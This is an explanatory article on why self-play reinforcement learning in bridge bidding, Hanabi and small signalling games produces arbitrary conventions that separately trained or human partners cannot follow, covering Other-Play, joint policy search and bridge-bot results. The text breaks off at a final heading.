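# Why self-play learning in cooperative card games produces conventions that human partners cannot follow

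## How partners signal in bridge and Hanabi, and what self-play is

Contract bridge and Hanabi are card games in which partners hold different information and may share it only through legal moves, which are bids in bridge and hints in Hanabi. Players have far more to communicate than they can express literally this way, so partners give the moves extra meanings, which help only if both partners use the same ones. People learn these meanings from books or regular partners, or work out what a sensible partner must have intended. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained programs that develop their own meanings by playing large numbers of games with copies of themselves. Such a program may play very well with a copy of itself but badly with a person, because the person has learned different meanings or cannot work out the program's.

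### Bidding in bridge

Bridge has four players in two partnerships, North–South and East–West. Each player receives 13 of the 52 cards and at first sees only those. The players then bid in an auction, which settles how many tricks one side has to win and which suit, if any, will be trumps. After the auction, they play 13 tricks, one card each per trick. The highest trump wins the trick or, if nobody plays a trump, the highest card of the suit led.

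At each turn in the auction, a player chooses among at most 38 calls. Thirty-five of them are bids, which combine a level from one to seven with one of five strains. In rising order, the strains are clubs (♣), diamonds (♦), hearts (♥), spades (♠) and no trump (NT). A bid of 2♥ is an offer to win eight tricks (six plus the level) with hearts as trumps. Each new bid must have a higher level than the last bid, or the same level and a higher strain. The other three calls are pass, double, which raises the stakes on an opponent's bid, and redouble, which raises them again. Once three players in a row pass over a bid, it becomes the contract. *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (Tian, Gong and Jiang, 2020) puts the number of possible hands at about 635 billion, so a few calls can describe a player's hand only roughly.

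The scoring makes even a rough description of a hand valuable. A side that fulfils its contract earns a large bonus if the contract was 3NT or anything from 4♥ upwards (a "game"), and larger ones at levels six and seven. A side that falls short loses points. Partners therefore want to know whether a bonus is within reach before committing. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (Lockhart, Burch and colleagues, 2020) explains that this gives them a reason to use the low bids to exchange information. Each bid also uses up room, since every later bid must be higher, so a player with a weak hand may bid high to take that room away from the opponents. The opening bid of 2♥ once showed a very strong hand with hearts, but most players now use it for a weak hand with long hearts because the chance to obstruct comes up more often.

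A partnership's bidding system is its whole set of agreements. Standard American Yellow Card (SAYC) is a common, simple one. The American Contract Bridge League (ACBL) created it for events in which every pair had to play the same methods, and online players later adopted it for casual partnerships. The ACBL's booklet (2006) covers the auction below, in which East and West pass throughout. "Points" are the usual count of high cards: four for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen, and one for a jack.

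| Call | Literal content | Meaning in SAYC |
|---|---|---|
| South: 1NT | Seven tricks, no trumps | 15–17 points and a balanced hand |
| North: 2♥ | Eight tricks, hearts trumps | Five or more spades; nothing about hearts |
| South: 2♠ | Eight tricks, spades trumps | Normal reply to 2♥ |
| North: 3NT | Nine tricks, no trumps | Enough for game; South to choose 3NT or 4♠ |
| South: 4♠ | Ten tricks, spades trumps | Prefers spades |

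South's 1NT is a natural bid because it describes a hand suited to the contract it names. North's 2♥ is an artificial bid, called a "transfer", and has nothing to do with hearts. If North holds ♠KQ874 ♥62 ♦A95 ♣J83, the two hands together have 25 to 27 points, which is usually enough for game, and the auction reaches game with the right trump suit. If South took 2♥ literally and passed, the pair would play an eight-trick contract with hearts as trumps, where North has only two small ones, and could not earn the game bonus.

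In SAYC, if West, who calls between South and North, bids 2♦ over 1NT, transfers no longer apply and North's 2♥ has its natural meaning, showing hearts. Expert partnerships agree on so many such distinctions that their notes run to hundreds of pages, and under the rules they must disclose all of it to opponents.

### Hints in Hanabi

Hanabi is a purely cooperative game for two to five players, who hold their cards facing outwards so that each sees every hand except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI because success depends heavily on reading a partner's intentions. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25.

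On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards of that kind in one partner's hand, which uses one of the team's eight information tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack restores a token. A card played in the right order joins its stack. If a card is played out of order, it is wasted and the team loses one of its three lives. Losing the third life ends the game with a score of zero under the published rules, though much of the research literature counts the cards already on the stacks.

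Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the opening tokens, 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. That is too few to establish both colour and rank for all 25 cards the team needs to play. Players infer the rest from a partner's choice of hint.

In one of their examples, a player holds a red 1, which the team could use at once, and a yellow 1, which it could not. A partner points out the red card. Taken literally, the player learns only that this card is red and the others are not. But hint tokens are scarce, and the partner would have little reason to spend one on a card that the player should just keep. So the player infers that the card is playable and plays it without knowing its rank. The player may also suspect that another card in the hand is a useless 1, since a hint about rank would otherwise have been the obvious choice.

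Experienced players also use a more advanced signal called the "finesse". Suppose Ann tells Carl that he holds a 2. The card is a red 2, which cannot be played yet because the red stack is empty, but Carl will assume it is the white 2 that the team needs next. Bea, who plays between them, can see Carl's card and foresees his mistake. She concludes that Ann must be counting on a red 1 in Bea's own hand, most likely the card she drew last, and plays it. Carl can then play his red 2, so the team adds two cards to the stacks using one token.

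Both examples rely on reasoning about why a partner acted, but players can also use a code that doesn't require it. HatBot, a hand-written program for five-player games, works out a recommended action for each of its four partners and assigns each action a number. It adds the numbers using modular arithmetic, which keeps only a remainder, and gives the hint that stands for the result. Each partner can see the other three partners' hands, so it works out their recommendations, subtracts those numbers and is left with its own. The colour or rank in the hint may have no bearing on what the partner should do. Bard and colleagues think people could learn HatBot's code but would not find it intuitive. WTFWThat, which uses a similar code, averaged 24.83 points in four-player games, against 21.78 for FireFlower, whose creator gave it human-style conventions. This gap gives a learning program some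 incentive to move away from human conventions.

### What makes a meaning a convention

The standard philosophical account of such arrangements comes from David Lewis, in *Convention*, a book of 1969, and it is still arguably the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Lewis starts from coordination problems, situations in which people want their actions to fit together and more than one combination would do. Two people who want to meet must go to the same place, and it hardly matters which. In the full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, a regularity R in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention when the following hold, and it is common knowledge in the population that they do:

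1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers universal conformity to R, provided that at least all but one conform.
5. Everyone would have the same preference about some alternative R′, incompatible with R, if at least all but one conformed to that.

The transfer bid fits Lewis's definition of a convention. The population is one partnership, which is large enough under his definition. R is the practice of bidding 2♥ to show five spades and understanding the bid that way, and R′ is the natural practice, in which 2♥ shows hearts. The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary. Some later philosophers, including Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, which suits these games better than a yes-or-no test. Beginners at Hanabi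 start signalling playable cards in their first game without agreeing to do so, but hardly anyone would guess that 2♥ shows spades, and nobody would guess HatBot's arithmetic.

Lewis's definition is harder to apply to a trained network, because it is doubtful that a network expects anything or shares common knowledge with its copy. Tyler Burge objected to the definition for a different reason, arguing that even human participants need not know that an alternative exists. He thought the arbitrariness of a convention lies in the situation and its history, and this account can apply to programs without any claim about their minds. Bard and colleagues call talk of a learned agent's conventions a convenient abstraction, since the agent learns one overall way of playing and stores no separate agreements. In what follows, a convention is an agreed meaning for an action that goes beyond its direct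 effect in the game, where another meaning would have worked as well.

People can follow some conventions that they would struggle to describe. Lewis's example is two rowers who fall into a common rhythm, which he observes would be very hard to put into words, though anyone in the boat can catch on to it. A program's convention might be unfamiliar but easy to explain, or it might be hard to explain at all.

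### Reinforcement learning, self-play and cross-play

A player's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has seen. In the programs discussed here, the policy is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains this network by trial and error, so nobody has to tell the program what a bid or hint should mean. The program plays, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts the network to make choices that led to high rewards more likely.

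In self-play, copies of the program take all the seats. The player that makes a bid and the partner that interprets it run on the same network and change together during training. The reward depends on how well the pair does, so training reinforces any shared meaning that leads to good results, whether or not a person has ever used it. "Self-play" also refers to the score a program gets when its partner is a copy of itself.

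Cross-play is the score of a team whose members trained separately. They may come from different algorithms, or from one algorithm run twice with different random numbers. Bard and colleagues set a related challenge, called ad-hoc teamwork, in which an agent watches ten games among its future teammates and then must play with them. Cross-play is much easier to measure than play with people, but it is only a partial substitute because two programs could share a convention that no human would follow.

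### Double-dummy results and IMPs

In Hanabi, the team's score can serve directly as the reward. Researchers who train bridge bidders usually skip the card play and score the final contract by its double-dummy result, the number of tricks the declarer's side would take if all four players saw every card and played perfectly. A solver can compute these results in advance, and Tian and colleagues did so for 2.5 million training deals.

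Lockhart and colleagues point out two ways double-dummy play differs from real bridge. In a real game, opponents can use what the auction reveals when they play their cards. Double-dummy opponents already see every hand, so a program trained this way loses nothing in the play by describing its hand in detail. Real players also have to guess where cards lie, so they sometimes take a different number of tricks than double-dummy play would. A statistical study by a world-class player found that expert results are close to double-dummy ones on average.

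To reduce the effect of luck, two teams play each deal at two tables, so that each team holds the North–South cards once. The difference between the two scores converts to International Match Points (IMPs), which range from 0 to 24 and grow roughly with the square root of the difference. Tian and colleagues describe 0.1 IMPs per deal as a notable gain between programs, and about 1.5 as the difference between a top professional team and an advanced amateur one. Small gains take many deals to establish, and their 1,000-deal match had a standard error of 0.22, more than twice the notable gain. Lockhart and colleagues used 10,000 deals, which reduced the standard error to about 0.05.

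### Why the guarantee fails between partners

Self-play has a strong theoretical footing in two-player zero-sum games such as chess or two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can profit by deviating alone. Let u(x, y) be the first player's payoff, which the second player tries to keep low, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then

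u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y).

Each step in the chain holds because one of the two players is already doing as well as possible against the other. The chain ends where it began, so all four payoffs are equal, and x does as well against y′, a policy from a different equilibrium, as against y. No opponent can do better against x than y does. A program that reaches an equilibrium by playing itself therefore has a worst-case guarantee against strangers. Mathematicians have proved that several training methods reach such an equilibrium.

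Partners share one payoff, and both try to raise it. The second step of the chain, which relied on the second player pushing the payoff down, no longer holds. A simplified version of the transfer shows the consequence, with 1 for a bid that the partner understands and 0 for a misunderstanding:

| | Partner reads spades | Partner reads hearts |
|---|---|---|
| **Bidder uses 2♥ for spades** | 1 | 0 |
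| **Bidder uses 2♥ for hearts** | 0 | 1 |

Both cells with a 1 are equilibria, and self-play may settle on either. A bidder that learned one equilibrium and a partner that learned the other score 0 together, even though each plays as it was trained to.

Self-play between partners can also settle on a poor equilibrium. If no one on a Hanabi team gives informative hints or pays attention to hints, no player gains by changing first, and training that improves one player at a time may stay there. Tian and colleagues compare this to switching languages in a conversation, where switching alone is a bad choice even if the other person speaks the new language better.

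Bridge is zero-sum between the two partnerships, so an equilibrium between them would protect North and South as a pair against any opponents, provided both keep to the policies they trained with. This guarantee does not cover North playing with a new partner.

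## Small games in which self-play settles on an arbitrary code

In a few games much smaller than full bridge or Hanabi, we can use simple arithmetic to count the possible conventions and calculate the chance that two separately trained players share one. Nobody can list all the conventions that self-play might produce in the two larger games.

### A game with 40,320 perfect codes

Tian and colleagues study a communication game between a sender and a receiver. The sender sees one of 2^L equally likely secrets and sends L signals, each a 0 or a 1. The receiver sees the signals and guesses the secret. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

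There are 2^L different strings of L signals, exactly as many as there are secrets. The pair can therefore score 1 every time, provided that each secret has a string of its own and the receiver knows which is which. Such an assignment is a perfect code. The first secret can have any of the 2^L strings, the next any of the 2^L − 1 that remain, and so on, so the number of perfect codes is

(2^L)! = 2^L × (2^L − 1) × … × 2 × 1.

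This gives two codes for L = 1, 24 for L = 2 and 40,320 for L = 3. For L = 7 the number has 216 digits. All of the codes earn the same score, and the rules give no reason to prefer one.

Now suppose that two pairs train separately, and the sender from one pair plays with the receiver from the other. If the sender uses code c and the receiver uses code d, a secret s gets through only when c(s) = d(s). A training method with no built-in preference among the secrets is equally likely to give s any of the strings, so

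P(c(s) = d(s)) = 1/2^L.

For L = 3, each secret has a one in eight chance of being decoded correctly, the same as if the receiver ignored the signals and guessed. On average one secret is decoded correctly, whether there are eight secrets or 128, because each of the 2^L secrets has a chance of 1/2^L. With eight secrets, the two codes agree on all of them in one of every 40,320 pairings and on none of them in about 37%.

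### Why a half-formed code is hard to leave

Training does not always reach a perfect code. With L = 2 and secrets A to D, a pair might get stuck here:

| Secret | Sender's signals | Receiver's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 00 | A |
| B | 01 | B |
| C | 10 | C |
| D | 10 | C |

The sender never uses 11, and the receiver would answer it with C. The pair scores 3/4. It could score 1 by using 11 for D, but both players would have to change. If only the sender changes, the receiver still answers 11 with C. If only the receiver changes, the score stays the same because the sender never sends 11. The receiver could answer 10 with D instead, but the pair would then lose C. Neither player gains by changing alone, so the pair is in a poor equilibrium, like the Hanabi team that ignores hints. Random experiments may still produce both changes together, since neither change lowers the score.

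Tian and colleagues compared several training methods on the game as L grows. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method used in strong poker programs, repeatedly adjusts each player to do better against the other's current policy. A2C is a standard reinforcement learning method that trains a neural network. The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) adds an explicit estimate of what each public action reveals. Their own method, joint policy search, starts from a finished CFR policy and tries changes to both players at once. The table gives average self-play scores, with an asterisk where at least one run found a perfect code. The last row is 1/2^L.

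| Method | L = 3 | L = 5 | L = 6 | L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR (1,000 runs) | 0.89* | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| A2C (10 runs) | 0.60* | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| BAD (50 runs) | 1.00* | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| CFR, then joint policy search (1,000 runs) | 1.00* | 1.00* | 1.00* | 1.00* |
| Guessing | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.008 |

From L = 5 upwards, none of the 1,000 CFR runs found a perfect code. At L = 7, A2C conveyed only two or three of the 128 secrets. Joint policy search solved the game every time because it can give 11 a meaning for both the sender and the receiver in a single step. Tian and colleagues proved that this version of the method never lowers the pair's score, and they later adapted it to full bridge bidding.

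But joint policy search helps only within a pair. Two pairs that each reach a perfect code for L = 3 have each picked one of 40,320 possible codes, and if they swap partners they will understand each other one time in eight on average. The same holds for pairs with half-formed codes, as long as the training method treats all secrets alike. In this game, then, a better self-play score does not improve play with strangers.

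### Thirty runs of Tiny Hanabi

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) reports an experiment in which separate training runs diverged in this way. It used a three-player version of Tiny Hanabi, a toy game that keeps little of Hanabi except the signalling. Player 1 alone sees the hand, which is A or B with equal probability, and picks one of two signals. Players 2 and 3 then each choose A or B, and everyone scores 1 if both choices match the hand and 0 otherwise. Either signal can stand for A, so there are two perfect conventions.

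MacQueen and Wright ran CFR 30 times, for 10,000 iterations each, and changed only the random starting point. Some runs settled on one convention and some on the other. In the worst combinations of players from different runs, the team scored about one point less than in training, and one point is the whole payoff. If the runs divide evenly and all three players come from different runs, both receivers share the sender's convention a quarter of the time, which is as often as two receivers would succeed by tossing coins.

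MacQueen and Wright also tested a variant of CFR on three-player Leduc poker, a small competitive card game. Players from different runs could face one another with very little loss. The calculated upper limit on this loss averaged less than 0.03 points, and the actual losses were smaller. Their explanation is that the part of Leduc poker that self-play reaches is close to a set of two-player zero-sum games, where the guarantee for self-play holds.

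### The lever game and Other-Play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, looked for a way to train players to cooperate with strangers. In zero-shot coordination, players who trained separately must cooperate without any practice games together. They may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on what it produces.

The main illustration is a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one without communicating, and they score 1 if they choose the same lever and 0 if they don't. If the levers look alike, each player can only pick at random, and the expected score is 1/10. Suppose instead that matching on one particular lever scores 0.9, while matching on any of the other nine still scores 1. If both players pick at random among those nine, they match with probability 1/9 and expect about 0.11. If both choose the 0.9 lever, which they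 can identify because it is the only one with that value, they score 0.9 every time.

Self-play will not normally find this solution, because a pair that trains together can settle on one of the other levers and earn 1. Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, changes the objective. Let J(x, y) be the expected score when the first player uses policy x and the second uses policy y. Self-play looks for the x and y that make J(x, y) as large as possible. Other-Play uses the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game these are the 9! ways to shuffle the levers that pay 1. If φ is a symmetry, φ(y) is the policy y with its labels shuffled in that way. Other-Play maximises

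the average of J(x, φ(y)) over all symmetries φ.

Suppose the first player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability a, and the second with probability b. Shuffling leaves b alone but spreads the second player's remaining probability, 1 − b, evenly over the other nine levers. Whichever of the nine the first player pulls, the second pulls the same one with probability (1 − b)/9. The Other-Play objective is therefore

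0.9ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/9.

When the nine levers worth 1 point are shuffled independently for each player, the expected score is 0.9 if both players always pull the 0.9 lever and 1/9 if neither ever does. No other probabilities of pulling the 0.9 lever give an expected score above 0.9. An agreement to pull one of the nine equal levers, such as the third, scores 1 in self-play but averages only 1/9 after the shuffle.

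This average is also the score that two strangers can expect if they used the same method separately and have no common labels. Their labels are in effect shuffled independently. Shuffling both players' labels in the same way never changes the score, so independent shuffling gives the same average as shuffling only one player's labels at random. During training, the program still plays with a copy of itself, but each copy's labels are shuffled independently in every game. A habit that depends on particular labels then fails and earns no reward.

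Hu and colleagues ran self-play and Other-Play 30 times each on the lever game. Pairs trained by self-play scored 1 together but failed with partners from other runs, while pairs trained by Other-Play scored 0.9 in both cases. In Hanabi, they shuffled the five colours, which the rules treat alike, but not the ranks, because a 1 has to be played before a 2. Shuffling the colours considerably raised the agents' scores with partners they had not trained with.

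### Where Other-Play cannot help

The communication game has no counterpart to the 0.9 lever. Renaming the secrets is a symmetry of the game, provided that the receiver's possible answers get the same new names. If the receiver's secrets are renamed at random, it is equally likely to answer any string with any of the 2^L secrets, so it is right with probability 1/2^L. Other-Play training has nothing to improve, because every pair gets this score, whether it has a perfect code, has a half-formed code, or ignores the signals altogether.

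Other methods would not do better. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that players who share a training method but no labels cannot score higher than the best Other-Play score. Off-belief learning, a later method, does not help here because it builds on the literal content of a hint, and these signals have none.

Other-Play can also produce several equally good policies that are incompatible with each other. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of two players who each pull one of two levers, twice. They gain a point when they match and lose one when they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. Whether they match in the first round is luck. If they do, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Each plan has an expected total of 0.5, and both are optimal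 under Other-Play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always miss in the second round after matching in the first, and their expected total falls to −0.5. In experiments, some Other-Play runs learned to repeat and others learned to switch.

The authors fixed this with a tie-break. Each designer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with a randomly generated network that all designers share, and keeps the policy with the highest score. The results came close to the theoretical best, but they still found the solution unsatisfactory because the shared network is itself an arbitrary agreement, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to do without. A person might well choose to repeat because it is simpler, but a preference for simplicity comes from outside the game's rules.

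Another drawback is that the designer has to supply the symmetries. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, 2025) avoided this by adding a large bonus for keeping choices random. They proved that, for policies stored as a table, a large enough bonus leads every idealised training run to the same policy, which respects all the game's symmetries. Separately trained players are then fully compatible, but the researchers warned that they may all play badly. In the communication game they would have to play badly, because a sender that treats all secrets alike conveys nothing.

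*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on a game in which two players must choose the same card out of five. Over 48 runs, pairs trained by ordinary self-play always matched their training partners but did no better than chance with strangers. Other-Play pairs stayed at chance even with their own partners, and large randomness bonuses didn't get strangers above chance either. When each agent could see which card its partner was attending to, and was trained to direct its attention to cards that the partner would look at, agents chose the same card 87% of the time with their training partners and 82% with strangers. They coordinated through something both could observe during the game instead of a prior agreement.

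Strangers can also find it easier to agree on a code when some signals take more effort than others. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) considers signals that take different amounts of energy and meanings that occur with different frequencies. Strangers can then, in principle, pair the signal that takes the least energy with the most common meaning, the next lowest with the next most common, and so on. Bridge and Hanabi offer some help of this kind, since a high bid in Bridge uses up more bidding room than a low one and a hint in Hanabi refers to actual cards. The communication game without such differences is a worst case in this respect.

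Labels can help too if they mean the same to both players. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same landmark. Language models read a game's description in words, so one might expect them to benefit. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal for free by leaving a light on or off, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. If they haven't agreed what the light means, Bob is as likely to guess wrong as right, so signalling earns 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

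In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called it the natural convention for "on" to mean the dog. Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%, and the rest of the time it turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

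### Arbitrary codes and codes that are hard to describe

The perfect codes in the communication game are equally arbitrary, but some are much easier to teach than others. If L = 7 and the secrets are the numbers from 0 to 127, one perfect code is the number in binary, and another is the number in binary with every digit flipped. A stranger could learn either code from a one-sentence description. To learn most of the others, the stranger would have to memorise a list of 128 entries.

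Singling out one code among 128! possibilities takes about 716 binary digits. There are too few shorter strings to describe every code, so in any fixed language for describing codes, fewer than one code in a thousand has a description of under 706 digits. Self-play rewards all the codes equally. A neural network's design may still favour regular codes, so the only way to find out which kind a program has learned is to examine it.

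Hu and colleagues found that one of their Hanabi agents used colour hints of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card in the partner's hand. Other-Play had not prevented this, because the rule treats all colours alike. No newcomer would guess the rule, but anyone could follow it after hearing it once.

Two-suit mini-bridge, another of Tian and colleagues' small games, produced a less tidy convention. In the version described here, each partner holds four cards, and any number of hearts from zero to four is equally likely. The rest are spades. The partners take turns to bid, and a bid of k in a suit succeeds if they hold at least 4 + k cards of that suit between them. Success earns 2^(k−1) points and failure costs one. Joint policy search found a policy that averages 1.84 points, the best score known. Under this policy, player 1 opens 1♠ only with four spades, and player 2 replies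 as follows:

| Player 2's hearts | Reply to 1♠ | Final contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2♠ | 4♠, succeeds |
| 1 | 2♠ | 3♠, succeeds |
| 2 | 2♥ | 2♠, succeeds |
| 3 | Pass | 1♠, succeeds |
| 4 | 2♥ | 4♠, fails |

When player 2 has two hearts, the 2♥ reply works rather like a transfer in bridge. Player 1 bids 2♠ and player 2 passes, whereas a direct 2♠ reply would lead player 1 to bid 3♠. But player 2 also bids 2♥ with four hearts, and not with three. With four hearts opposite four spades, no contract can succeed, so once player 1 has opened, the pair loses a point whatever it does. Since every reply earned the same reward, 2♥ picked up this second meaning by accident.

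"Two or four hearts, but not three" accurately describes the bid, but it is only a list of cases, and a partner who knew part of the list could not work out the rest. The list is short here because there are only five possible hands. Full bridge has vastly more, and a network could fit its bids to them with a great many such exceptions. A partner can follow an arbitrary rule, such as the one about the fifth card, once somebody states it, but if a bid's meaning has been fitted case by case, there may be no statement of it short enough to learn.

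## Bridge bidders trained by self-play

Researchers who train programs to bid in full bridge usually test them against WBridge5, a free program by Yves Costel that won world computer championships in 2005, 2007, 2008 and 2016. WBridge5 follows hand-written rules to bid a human system. Many papers report a margin against it in IMPs per deal, so their results are roughly comparable. The margin measures how well two copies of a new program bid together against opponents who bid differently, not how well either copy would do with another partner.

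### Learning to bid against silent opponents

Yeh and Lin (2016), in *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a bidder on raw cards, without human bidding rules or measures such as the point count. They simplified the game by having the opponents always pass, so the partners only had to find the best contract for their combined hands.

Yeh and Lin had a practical reason for not using human bidding systems. People have to memorise a system, so its rules must be simple, but simple rules overlap and may recommend different bids for the same hand. Regular partners learn through practice how to resolve such conflicts, but a program that copies the rules has no such experience. Yeh and Lin reasoned that a system made for programs need not be simple, and that a program could practise with itself.

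The researchers used 100,000 deals for training. For each deal, they gave out the opponents' 26 cards at random five times and averaged each possible contract's double-dummy score over the five layouts. They then calculated how many IMPs each contract fell short of the best one. A neural network learned to predict this shortfall for each possible bid from the player's cards and the bids so far.

The value of an early bid depends on what the partner does next, so the bid has no score of its own. The usual method, Q-learning, estimates this value from the network's own prediction for the next bid, so errors accumulate over the auction. Yeh and Lin instead had the current networks finish the auction and used the loss from the resulting contract. In auctions of up to four bids, this reduced the average loss from 2.88 to 2.70 IMPs.

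Experimenting was also difficult. Learning programs often try a random action occasionally, but a random bid misinforms the partner. When 10% of its bids were random, the program's average cost was 2.87, worse than the 2.76 it reached with no deliberate experiments. It did best, at 2.70, when it received a bonus for trying bids it had rarely used. The bonus encouraged it to spread its hands over more bids, so that each bid could carry more information, but the program still decided which hands went with which bid.

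On 20,000 test deals, WBridge5 had an average cost of 3.00, about 0.3 IMPs worse than the best learned bidder. Each program bid the same pairs of hands with its own partner, and the two never played each other.

Yeh and Lin also tested a version of their program that opened the bidding according to SAYC and learned all later bids for itself. After they removed SAYC's weak openings, which have no use when the opponents are silent, this version's cost was 2.78, compared with 2.68 for the unrestricted program. The SAYC version kept about 70% of the unrestricted program's improvement over WBridge5. In a later journal article with the same title, Yeh, Hsieh and Lin presented the system as able to learn with or without human knowledge.

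### From expert data to pure self-play

In 2019, Jiang Rong, Tao Qin and Bo An trained a bidder for contested auctions, in which both sides bid, starting with data from human experts. As Tian and colleagues describe it, one network learned from this data to estimate hidden cards, and a second learned to choose bids using those estimates. The two networks then improved together through self-play. Tian and colleagues report that the bidder beat WBridge5 by 0.25 IMPs per deal, but they give no number of deals or error estimate, and they could not fully reproduce the work.

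Also in 2019, Qucheng Gong, Yu Jiang and Yuandong Tian trained a network entirely by self-play, without human data. They used A2C, the standard reinforcement learning method from the communication game. The network beat WBridge5 by 0.41 IMPs per deal, but over only 64 deals. *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (Kita et al., 2024) lists the standard error as 0.27, which looks too small. Tian and colleagues' later match of 1,000 deals had a standard error of 0.22, which implies that results on single deals have a standard deviation of about 7 IMPs. Over 64 deals, that would give a standard error of nearly 0.9. Even if the error was only 0.27, the match was too short to establish that the network was better than WBridge5.

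Tian and colleagues trained a similar program as the starting point for joint policy search. The program beat Yeh and Lin's bidder by 2.99 IMPs per deal, partly because that bidder was designed for opponents who never bid and did poorly in contested auctions even after some fixes. Against WBridge5, the new program won by 0.29 IMPs per deal, with a standard error of 0.22.

Tian and colleagues then tried to improve their bidder by conventional means. A larger network did not help. Also training the network to estimate the partner's hand, as Rong and colleagues had done, made the bidder worse, and its margin over Yeh and Lin's bidder fell to 2.53 when this task had the most weight. Tian and colleagues took these failures as a sign that improving one player's policy at a time was not enough.

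### How joint policy search changes both partners' policies

As in the communication game, a new meaning for a bid is useful only if both partners adopt it. Suppose a pair never opens 2♦, and that on 2% of deals the opener holds a kind of hand on which it now passes. If the opener bid 2♦ with this hand and the partner replied 4♥, the pair would gain 3 IMPs. But the partner's present policy is to pass 2♦, which would cost the pair 1 IMP. (These figures are invented.)

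- If only the opener changes, the pair loses 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 IMPs per deal.
- If only the partner changes, the score stays the same, because the opener never bids 2♦.
- If both change, the pair gains 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 IMPs per deal.

Joint policy search evaluates the two changes together. Tian and colleagues proved that the total change in the expected score is the sum, over every decision that changes, of

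(chance of reaching the decision under the new policy) × (value of the new call − value under the old policy).

Both values assume that all later calls follow the old policy. In the example, the opener's change contributes 0.02 × (−1) = −0.02. The partner's change contributes 0.02 × (3 − (−1)) = 0.08, because 4♥ turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 3. The sum is 0.06, as before. The first factor has to use the new policy because the partner never hears 2♦ under the old one, so its new reply would contribute 0. The formula also reduces computation, because a program can calculate the old values once and then compare many combinations of changes.

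Full bridge has far too many possible deals and auctions for an exact calculation, so Tian and colleagues used samples. They started from the program they had already trained and let it continue with self-play, but interrupted a small share of the games for a search:

1. The search stops the auction at some point and tries different calls for the player whose turn it is.
2. After each of these calls, it samples the next opponent's response five times, using the current network.
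3. It then tries different calls for the partner. For each, it finishes the auction five times with the current network and calculates the scores, which makes 25 trial auctions for every combination.
4. It picks the best combination of calls and adds the resulting auction to the games from which the network learns.

Both partners use the same network, so training on an auction that includes a 2♦ bid can change both when the program bids 2♦ and how it replies to 2♦.

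The search works from a sampled deal with all four hands visible. A combination might be best on that deal only by luck, and the players wouldn't know when to use it because they can't see the other hands. Tian and colleagues therefore combined the result on the sampled deal with the network's estimates for all the deals that look the same to the player. Their proof that joint policy search never lowers the score doesn't cover this sampled version or a game with opponents.

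The best version, which searched in 1% of games and trained for 14 days, beat WBridge5 by 0.63 IMPs per deal over 1,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.22. The 99.8% probability that Tian and colleagues give for winning a standard match fits a match of 1,000 deals. With the same average and variation, the chance of winning a 64-deal match would be about 77%.

The match against WBridge5 is weak evidence that the search itself helped. After two days of training, versions with search scored 0.44 and 0.38, and the program without search had scored 0.29, all with errors of about 0.2. Matches against ten other self-play bidders, which Tian and colleagues had trained from different random numbers, give a clearer picture:

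| Further training | IMPs per deal against ten other bidders |
|---|---|
| Self-play without search | 0.27 ± 0.13 |
| Search over one player's calls | 0.37 ± 0.11 |
| Joint policy search in 5% of games | 0.66 ± 0.11 |

Making both partners experiment at random at the same time reduced the margin over Yeh and Lin's bidder from 2.99 to about 2.4. The benefit therefore seems to come from selecting changes that fit together.

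### Learning from WBridge5 before self-play

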